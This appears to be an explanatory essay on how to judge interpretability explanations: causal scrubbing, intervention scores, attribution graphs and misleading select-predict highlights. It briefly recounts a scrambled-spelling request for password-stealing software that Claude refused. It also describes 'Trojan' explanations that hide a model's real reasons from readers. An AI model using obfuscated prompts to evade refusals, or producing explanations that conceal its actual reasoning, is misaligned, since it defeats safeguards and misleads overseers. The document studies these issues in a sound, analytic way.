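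Researchers disagree about whether to test a part's irrelevance by resampling its value or by setting it to zero. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, favours resampling. It argues that calling a part irrelevant usually means that it carries no relevant information about this particular input, not that the network would work without it. Setting the part to zero or to its average tests a slightly different network. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, favour zero ablation because replacement values can still contain useful information. They report that well-known circuits fall to nearly random performance when run in isolation.

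Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Resampling suits an explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but not a claim that the circuit could do the task by itself. Yu and colleagues' result is a good reason not to make that claim. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported with it.

### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

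Redwood Research developed resampling into a test of whole explanations. The researchers first write down a hypothesis, which pairs parts of the network with the steps of a simpler graph. In one example, a network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. Part C and the third number supposedly don't matter.

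If the hypothesis is right, the researchers can replace A's activity on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. They can replace C's activity with its activity on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works back from the output to the input, and at each part it chooses at random among the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent there, so a single scrubbed run can combine activity from many inputs.

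The researchers then compare the network's average performance over many scrubbed runs with its undisturbed performance. Most scrubbed runs would contain the wrong third number, so performance would fall if the network actually relied on it.

Causal scrubbing comes closer than the other tests to measuring the loss that matters. A lossy account treats processes that differ in some details as the same, and scrubbing swaps those details to test whether anything depended on them. It also tests more of the account than ordinary ablation does, because it shuffles activity within the account's steps as well as outside them.

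Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The method compares averages, so one error can offset another. A hypothesis that every detail matters passes automatically because it permits no replacements, so a good score means little unless the hypothesis is specific. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis, then making it more precise while watching the score.

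The method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues think this is often impractical. Redwood Research's own trials used a two-layer language model and a small network that checks whether parentheses balance.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Interchange-intervention accuracy also tests replacements that should make a difference. It is the score that Sutter and colleagues used for their maps:

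accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the simple model's answer / all swaps tried

This measure is based on the theory of causal abstraction developed by Geiger and colleagues, and a perfect abstraction scores 1. Unlike output agreement, it can show that it is wrong to describe a counting network as sorting its list.

This score needs a baseline as well. In the equality circuit, B1 records whether the first pair of items matches. Copying B1 from another input changes the answer only if the first pair matches in one input and not in the other. Suppose researchers mistake some inactive unit for B1, so that their swaps never change anything. If pairs match half the time, the network will still agree with the circuit on 50% of the swaps. If pairs match 90% of the time, it will agree on

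1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. A score of 82% could therefore be respectable or worthless, depending on how the researchers chose their inputs. Reporting the swaps that should change the answer separately would remove the ambiguity.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may not use the algorithm or the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong alignment between algorithm and network can miss causal structure that is there. Searching with more flexible maps reduces that risk, but such maps reached perfect scores even on Sutter and colleagues' untrained models. The score also covers only the variables in the simple model, so an account can score perfectly while omitting nearly everything else.

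### Shorter accounts and shorter proofs

None of these tests penalises length. The complete network passes all of them, as Miller and colleagues note for faithfulness and completeness, so a measure of accuracy needs a measure of size beside it. Description length combines the two. It adds the bits needed to write down the account to the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

total length = length of the account + length of the corrections

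Suppose two rules predict a network's yes-or-no answers on 1,000 inputs. The first takes 200 bits to write down and is wrong on ten inputs. Identifying one input among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the corrections add about 100 bits, for a total of about 300. The second rule takes 500 bits and makes no mistakes. The first rule is better by this measure because its mistakes take few bits to list.

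But a mistake that adds little to the total can still be harmful. The total would be the same if those ten inputs were the only ones on which the network made a dangerous decision. The length also depends on the language the account is written in, since "It sorts the list" is short only for someone who already knows what sorting is.

Compact proofs connect length and accuracy differently. Researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, the verifier should return a bound as close as possible to the true performance, using as little computation as possible.

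*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that output the largest number in a list. Without an explanation, a verifier can run the network on every list, which takes 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Suppose the explanation is that attention finds the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier can then check the finding and the copying separately, which covers many lists at once. The guarantee rests on the actual weights, so it holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then probably be too weak to be useful.

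The experiments gave preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proof, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst effect that anything left unexplained could have, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next. A good explanation can therefore give a weak bound if the network is slightly messy. The networks had a single attention layer and no MLP, so it is unclear whether the method could work for a full language model.

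### How small can a subgraph be?

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured a version of the trade between size and error in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They kept a fixed share of a model's connections, set the rest to zero, and compared the resulting probabilities for the next token with those of the full model. As their measure of error they used total variation distance:

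error = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

where P(v) is the full model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the subgraph's. If the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the subgraph gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. Unlike a score based on the right answer, this covers the whole distribution, including the model's mistakes and doubts.

The ideal would be to find the subgraph of a given size with the smallest error, but there are far too many to try. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a 100-token text gives about five million edges, because each head has a separate edge from each token to each later one. The s-Trace method therefore builds an approximation:

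1. Start at the last position in the last layer, where the model makes its prediction.
2. Score each incoming edge by the size of the numbers it carries, as a share of everything that arrives at the same point.
3. Add the edge with the highest score. The edges that lead into its source then become candidates too.
4. Repeat until the subgraph has the chosen number of edges.

Kervadec and colleagues tested subgraphs of 26 sizes for thousands of short Wikipedia passages. Subgraphs with less than 0.01% of the edges had large errors. With around 0.1%, they recovered the model's most likely next token. With around 1%, they recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability. Recovering more took about ten times as many edges, each of which contributed little.

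The first edges to make a large difference were mostly in the early layers, which supplied about 80% of the edges in the 0.1% subgraphs. These edges gave a rough prediction. Edges added later came increasingly from the later layers and from attention, and they gradually restored the probabilities of less likely tokens. Common words tended to need fewer edges than rare ones. Uncertain predictions tended to need more edges, though that correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 across the models.

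The percentages are estimates. A better search might find smaller subgraphs with the same error, and a large activation isn't necessarily an important cause. Zero ablation may push the model into states it never normally reaches, though a gentler variant gave similar results. In a separate check, removing the selected attention and MLP edges from the full model made its predictions much worse, which suggests that the method finds edges that matter.

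Someone explaining only why one token ranked highest may be able to ignore 99.9% of the edges. Explaining how much probability the model gave that token, or which alternatives came close, requires many more edges. A short account that is adequate for the first purpose can therefore be badly incomplete for the second.

Yet 0.1% of five million edges is about 5,000. Specifying which 5,000 can take up to about 57,000 bits, whereas thirty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry at most about 400. The subgraphs for different texts overlap considerably, so a reader who already knew the common part would need less information, but even a description a tenth as long would be far too long to fit in thirty words. A short account therefore has to describe what large groups of edges do together, as B1 does for two hidden units, and researchers can check that description only by intervening on the groups.

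## What is discarded on the way from a language model to an attribution graph?

Circuit tracing is one way to describe what large groups of edges do together. It starts with everything a language model computes on a prompt and ends with a diagram a person can read. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company.

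In the second paper's opening example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model first represents Texas internally, then uses that representation to produce the capital. This account summarises an attribution graph, a causal graph of features drawn for one prompt. Getting from the model's computation to this account takes eight stages, and each one discards something.

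| Stage | What researchers do | What they lose | Does the loss stay visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Pick one prompt and one output | What the model does on other prompts | Yes, the graph displays its prompt and output |
| Replace | Swap the MLPs for features that are easier to interpret | Activity that the features fail to rebuild | Yes, as error nodes |
| Freeze | Hold attention and normalisation at their recorded values | Why attention went where it did | No |
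| Compute | Draw an arrow for each direct effect between active features | Thresholds and inactive features | No |
| Prune | Keep the most influential nodes and arrows | Many weaker causes | Only as a lower score |
| Group | Merge features that play similar roles | Differences between the merged features | Only to someone who opens the group |
| Name | Label each feature or group | Whatever the label doesn't cover | Only to someone who checks the label against examples |
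| Tell | Turn the diagram into a sentence | Most of the remaining routes and all the strengths | No |

### One prompt, one word

An attribution graph explains why a model favoured a particular word at one point in a particular text. The Dallas graph doesn't show what would happen if the question named Chicago or used different wording. It also explains only part of the prediction. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) graphed the same question for a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which also predicted "Austin", but with a probability of only 0.30.

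Ameisen and colleagues would prefer connections that hold on every prompt. They can calculate a fixed weight between any two features, and for simple addition these weights formed a clear pattern. In general, though, a significant share of even the strongest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A diagram with these weights would contain links the model probably never uses. Restricting the graph to one prompt avoids this distortion but omits the many connections the model uses only on other prompts.

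### Features in place of MLPs

Because single neurons are so hard to interpret, researchers train a substitute for the MLP, known as a transcoder. It receives the same input x as the MLP and tries to produce the same output y:

a = JumpReLU(W₁x)

ŷ = W₂a

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned parameters, a is a long list of feature activations, and ŷ is the rebuilt output. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training brings ŷ close to y while keeping most features at zero, because rarely active features are more likely to respond to something recognisable. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the rebuilt MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

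Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its rebuilt outputs have an average normalised error of about 11.5%. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

A replacement model uses transcoders in place of all the original model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely token in 50% of cases. The test is demanding, since it leaves out easy predictions and a small error in an early layer can grow in later ones. Still, an explanation of this replacement model would often explain a different answer from the one the original gave.

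The researchers correct the replacement model for the prompt they are studying. They record the difference between each real MLP output and its rebuilt version, then add that difference back as a constant. With attention and normalisation also held at their recorded values, the corrected model exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. The added constants appear in the graph as error nodes. Arrows lead out of an error node but not into it, so the graph does not show its causes.

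Sometimes the errors hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software, writing part of the request in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, researchers rescale the arrows into each node so that their absolute strengths add up to 1.

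- The completeness score is the share of nodes' input that comes from features or words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt through features alone.

Suppose a graph contains a single chain from the word "Dallas" to a Texas feature, from there to a feature that promotes "Austin", and from there to the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is

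0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

because errors enter at every step.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

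Cross-layer features have an advantage partly because they shorten the chains, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, the graph from separate transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer, despite the better score.

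### What error nodes hide in an image model

The share of errors varies with what the graph explains. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. The part of the model they studied processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one feature, such as one for red areas of the image, rather than the whole picture.

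For 35 features in the text stream, other features supplied 84% of the input that the graphs were meant to explain, and error nodes supplied 3.5%. For 51 features in the image stream, other features supplied 46% and error nodes 30%. The error nodes here also include features that the researchers found but didn't trace further back. Mazur and colleagues conclude that an image graph accounts for roughly half of the input it is meant to explain.

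They also checked how much the graphs lose by leaving out very small contributions. In an exact graph, all the contributions would add up to the feature's input, apart from a constant. The relative error is

|sum of the contributions in the graph − actual total| / |actual total|

For image features, the error averaged 7.9% before pruning and 12.4% afterwards. Before pruning, it ranged from 0.4% to 28.8%, but Mazur and colleagues warn that this range partly reflects differences in the total used as the denominator. Leaving out 3 units gives an error of 6% if the total is 50, but 30% if the total is 10. A high percentage can therefore result from a small total rather than an unusually large loss. A low percentage can also be misleading, because losses in opposite directions can cancel. Pruning reduced the error for some features, which the researchers treat as an artifact of the measure.

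### Why did attention go there?

The replacement model keeps the original attention layers, but researchers treat the recorded attention weights as constants when they draw a graph. They do the same with normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each part of a layer uses it. This gives each active feature a fixed direct effect on every later one, an effect that would otherwise depend on everything else in the text.

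An attribution graph shows what information attention moved between words, but not why. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went there because "Aunt" was repeated. Earlier methods could explain this case in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could be considered a step backwards here.

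The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on words following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

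Neither of the two scores detects this kind of loss. A model with only attention layers has no MLPs to replace, so its graph would have no error nodes and a perfect replacement score. The graph would still leave out the whole mechanism for the sentence about Aunt Sally. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". In most of the examples in their papers, attention is not the interesting part.

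Attention plays a part even in the Dallas graph, which is one of the more favorable cases. Information about the state has to move from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. The graph can include this transfer, but not what made the model attend to the right word.

In principle, researchers could trace this as well. When a head attends from one word to another, features at the first word contribute to the query and features at the second to the key, so the product of the two splits into one contribution for each pair of features. But with 100 active features at each word, there are

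100 × 100 = 10,000

pairs for a single head and a single pair of words. Several heads may also share the work, in which case examining one head at a time could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues consider this one of the most important problems for future work.

### Exact sums, missing thresholds

Once attention and normalisation are constants, the strength of an arrow is

strength = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features

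and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. This sum is exact, so it can give the impression that the graph contains everything there is to know about how the causes combine. It leaves out the threshold.

As in the earlier weighted sum, the threshold determines whether one cause is enough. If a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 1.8 from a Texas feature and 0.9 from a feature for naming capitals, it activates only with both inputs when its threshold is 2, but with the Texas input alone when its threshold is 1.5. The graph's arrows and their strengths are the same in both cases.

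The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude has features that lead it to reply that it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When a prompt is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are therefore inactive and don't appear in its graph. To find them, Anthropic's researchers compared such prompts with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The comparison revealed a cause that neither graph would have contained by itself, but the researchers had to suspect beforehand which comparison would be useful.

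### From millions of arrows to a few dozen nodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. If A is the table of rescaled arrow strengths, the table of total influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct arrows, the second covers paths of two arrows, and so on. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

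The effect appears on a prompt where the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group. Anything pruned from the graph counts as an error in the completeness score.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could take in a 27-node graph at a glance, but 42% of the input to its nodes would be unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand and describe it as arbitrary.

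The influence score also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, because it is calculated from absolute values. A node that promotes "Austin" along one path and suppresses it equally along another would have no net effect on that output, yet it could score highly enough to stay in the graph.

### Eight groups or five

Features are often narrower than the concepts people use. In a prompt about an invented National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym the model has to produce, so the researchers merge the three features into one larger node, called a supernode. They tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed, so they group features by hand, which they acknowledge is laborious and probably loses information.

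Grouping features under one label hides the fact that the group's members can change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A box labelled 'say "during"' would therefore stand for different features in different graphs, though a reader would naturally take it for a single part of the model.

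Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping by testing features on additional prompts. A language model writes four or five variations on the original sentence, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature to one of four roles according to where it is active, and features with the same role and name form a group.

The extra prompts can change how we interpret a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one of Gemma's features is most active on the word "is", which might suggest that it detects that word. On the variations, it is also active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore name it 'Say "capital"'.

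Their Dallas graph started with 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight groups. A person had previously sorted 21 features from a Dallas graph for the same model into five groups.

| Dallas graph | Features grouped | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The replacement score here counts only influence that passes from the prompt to the output through grouped features. In the human version, which looks much more like published diagrams, 70% of the influence takes other routes. The automatic version captures more of the influence, but a group of dozens of features is harder to check than a group of four.

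The names can also introduce errors. Arithmetic allows an unusually strict check, because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on example texts. One feature detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as detecting any sum ending in 5, which would include 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many features related to refusing a request.

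Some features also respond to several unrelated things. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Including it is reasonable if it helps produce the answer on this prompt, but the group's name describes only why the researchers included the feature and omits the other things it responds to.

### What the sentence about Dallas leaves out

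The summary "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin" describes a single line from question to answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, describes two sources, the idea of Texas and the idea of saying a capital, that meet at the end of Claude's graph. The summary mentions the capital only as the destination, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than another city in Texas.

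Graphs of other prompts show similar parallel routes. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from "sport" to features for sports in general, and another runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing either route at its source had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other route. An account that described the routes as consecutive steps would therefore add a false link between them.

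When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with the graph because only the last digit changed. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 8 in 98 could suggest that the model added 9 to itself, but by that reasoning suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and it gave 91.

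The researchers also omit from their diagrams some features that the model needs but readers would find boring, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They deliberately don't score these final diagrams, so the scores for a pruned graph don't apply to the drawing made from it. They describe the published stories as simplifications of an already limited understanding.

A story can also use a word that implies more than the graph shows, such as "plan". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied whether language models choose a word in advance and adapt the preceding text to it. To call this planning, they require that an internal representation of the later word cause the model to produce both that word and a context that suits it.

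One study tested five versions of Qwen-3, an open model family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of such cases, while the two smallest always chose "a". The graphs for the largest model contained features for "accountant" that activated features for the right article.

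When Hanna and Ameisen set the accountant-type features to zero, the model did worse on prompts that needed "an". When they multiplied the features by five on prompts the model had got wrong, it did much better. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", the more common article. So "it planned the noun and chose the article to match" is a reasonable account of "an", but would overstate the plan's effect on "a".

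The features also appeared in models that failed the task, so finding an "accountant" feature in a graph is not enough to show that the model plans successfully. The result also did not generalize far. When writing verse, the larger models often found a rhyme for the end of a line but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

### A graph of the model or of its replacement?

The arrows in an attribution graph describe the corrected replacement model. Its output matches the original model's because the researchers added the difference back, so the match is not evidence that both models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and test the graphs by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

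These tests depend partly on how the researchers built the graph. If it has an arrow from A to B and they suppress A while attention stays fixed, B is almost certain to drop because of how the graph was constructed. The real test is whether the effect continues to C and on to the output. The researchers also usually intervened on whole groups of features, often had to push features to negative values to change the answer, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their results support the main line of an explanation much better than the exact strength of any arrow.

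They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its actual effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but over further layers the two models diverged considerably. Short chains therefore deserve more trust than long ones, unless someone has tested the long ones directly.

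Mazur and colleagues found similar agreement when they removed features from the original image model. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The text graphs did worse even though features accounted for far more of their input, so low error does not guarantee that a graph predicts interventions well.

Their most practical test tried to correct the image model's tendency to make stop signs and ladybirds red even when the prompt asks for another colour. The researchers suppressed the feature for red together with three others. The right colour appeared in 82.1% of images when those three came from the attribution graph, and in 76.7% when they were features often active together with the red one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But suppressing the features from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8%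 of images instead of 21.7%. The graph gave the researchers some information that a list of active features lacked, though less than its detail might suggest.

For the Dallas question, Birardi and Paulo tested whether changing the feature groups would change the answer. They asked Gemma the same question about a city in each of the 49 other states, suppressed the features for that city, state and capital, and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. They let attention change freely, because fixing it would have built in the effects. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 of 49 cases with the automatic groups and in 38 with the human ones. Random features from the same layers never made it switch, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, did so at most 6 times.

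This is good evidence that the labels pick out features that matter in the original model, but weaker evidence for the two-step account. Birardi and Paulo counted a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, and they often strengthened features to 20 times their usual activity or searched for a better setting. Strengthening the features for Austin could produce "Austin" even in a model that never used Texas as an intermediate step.

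To test the middle step, researchers have to change the features for the state and leave those for the city and the capital alone. Lindsey and colleagues manipulated the Texas step inside Claude, which is the right kind of test for that link, but that test doesn't check the other routes in the graph or explain why attention carried "Texas" to the end of the sentence.

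## Can an accurate causal account still mislead its reader?

Intervening on the Texas step tests whether an account is right about the model, but not what people take the account to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg studied this second problem in highlighted text, using classifiers built between 2016 and 2020 that sorted reviews and news stories into a few categories. These classifiers were far simpler than today's language models. Their developers knew the main steps of each decision because they had designed them, yet the highlights could still mislead readers.

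### Highlights that are faithful by construction

The film-review program with a selector and a predictor is an example of what Jacovi and Goldberg call select-predict. The selector m_s reads the whole text x and returns a mask h, which has a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. The predictor m_p chooses a label from what remains:

h = m_s(x)

label = m_p(h ⊙ x)

where h ⊙ x is the text with the dropped words blanked out. The kept words are the highlight. Researchers considered it faithful by construction, because the predictor saw no other words. Tao Lei and colleagues trained the two components together in 2016, and Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues did the same with another training method in 2019. A 2020 system called FRESH trained them one after the other.

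Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for these highlights. Someone disputing a decision could object that the program had ignored an important word. A developer could find out whether the selector had picked the wrong words or the predictor had misjudged the right ones. Someone who wanted advice could trust the program less if it highlighted only punctuation. All three uses assume that the selector only picks words and the predictor makes the decision, but nothing in the design ensures this.

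### A label hidden in the pattern

Suppose the selector works out the label itself, then highlights text near the start of the review if the label is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor can infer the label from the position and ignore the words. It is still true that the predictor received only the highlighted text, but a person reading those words would learn nothing about the decision.

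An accurate causal account can still mislead its readers if it carries information in a way they don't expect. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. For example, commas in the explanation could stand for one label and full stops for another.

To test whether real masks contained enough information for such a code, they trained a separate classifier to predict each program's decisions from the mask alone. The table shows how often the classifier was right on film reviews with two possible labels (IMDB) and news stories with four (AG News).

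| Program that made the mask | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2016 | 69.1% | 41.4% |
| Bastings and colleagues, 2019 | no result | 42.4% |
| FRESH, 2020 | 54.2% | 35.4% |

The masks carried some information about the decisions, which makes a code possible but doesn't show that the predictors used one. For example, if unhappy reviewers tend to save their verdict for the last line, a selector that only picks out the verdict will produce different masks for positive and negative reviews.

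A second test supports the same conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions from the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the highlighted text. For the 2016 program on IMDB, they were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when they used the same counts from the full reviews.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a select-predict system to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was right 96% of the time. A single dark or light value can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position. It only has to recognise the digit and pick one of ten positions, each of which the predictor has learned to associate with a digit.

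Jethani and colleagues also proved that training can favour such codes. They considered systems that train both components together and penalise each additional feature the selector picks. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature. The penalty is meant to keep highlights short enough to read, but the shortest highlight that lets the system predict the label may be a code.

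A predictor can also learn false signals from a selector that has no information about the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a randomly chosen 10% of each beer review. It classified the beer's aroma correctly for about 95% of the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real information about aroma. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and it did poorly on new reviews. If the selector is then trained too, it can learn to supply those patterns. In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the selector highlighted only a full stop for a favourable verdict on a beer's appearance.

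### "Iran" and "disappointed"

A highlighted full stop looks suspicious, but Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a case in which the highlight looks sensible. The review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A program labels it negative and highlights "disappointed".

In this story, the word "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. Changing it to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. But the developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country as a reason to dislike a film. The selector therefore chooses "negative" because of "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

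"Disappointed" is normally a less reliable sign than "Iran", since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But this selector passes the word on only when it has assigned a negative label, so the predictor can always infer the label from the word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A developer who trusted the highlight would try to correct how the program handles "disappointed" and leave its treatment of "Iran" unchanged.

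Jacovi and Goldberg's example doesn't require any intention to deceive, though they write that the model has an incentive to lie. Training a selector on human highlights and correct labels at the same time could be enough to produce the behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't measure how often this happens in real programs.

### The cost in accuracy

The third failure is that select-predict programs often make more mistakes than comparable models that read the whole text. On AG News, the 2019 program's error rate was 199% higher, or about triple. The 2016 program's was 33% higher on AG News and 160% higher on one set of film reviews. FRESH's was 90% higher on one set of short sentences and no higher on a reading-comprehension task. The underlying networks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

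People can usually mark the reasons for a decision without making a worse decision. Jacovi and Goldberg see the loss of accuracy as another sign that these programs aren't doing what people do when they highlight a text.

### What readers take a highlight to be

Jacovi and Goldberg trace all three failures to confusing two parts of an explanation. Causal attribution identifies which events caused which. Social attribution is the purpose or intent that people ascribe to those events. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move attributed emotions and intentions to them. Similarly, someone who sees marked words in a text assumes they were marked for a reason.

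There are two likely reasons, and they lead to different conclusions about the unmarked words.

| | Highlight as summary | Highlight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When did the selection happen? | Before the decision | After the decision |
| Are the words enough to reach the decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Could other words have influenced it? | No | Yes |

Someone who reads the highlighted word "disappointed" as a summary will conclude that "Iran" played no part. A select-predict program encourages this reading because selection is nominally the first step. But if the selector has already predicted a label, the program actually predicts, selects, and then predicts again. The highlight is then neither a fair summary nor evidence for the first prediction, which is the one that matters.

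Aligned faithfulness requires an account to be accurate and to fit the intent that readers ascribe to it. Meeting this requirement depends on the model as well as the wording. Developers could justify reading a selector's output as a summary only if the selector summarised without any knowledge of the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no system with such a selector.

### Deciding before highlighting

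Their own proposal, predict-select-verify, aims for the evidence reading instead:

1. The predictor reads the full text and chooses a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector proposes a highlight h.
3. The system runs the predictor again on the highlighted words and accepts them only if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The selector can no longer influence the label, and the program is as accurate as its full-text predictor. But the predictor has to handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and included randomly highlighted texts in its further training.

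The third step guarantees that the predictor would reach the same label from the highlighted words alone, but those words may leave out others that mattered, even the one that mattered most. Suppose a predictor scores "interesting" +2, "Iran" −3, "disappointed" −1 and every other word 0, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero.

| What the predictor reads | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
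| The whole review | −2 | negative |
| "disappointed" | −1 | negative |
| Everything except "Iran" | +1 | positive |

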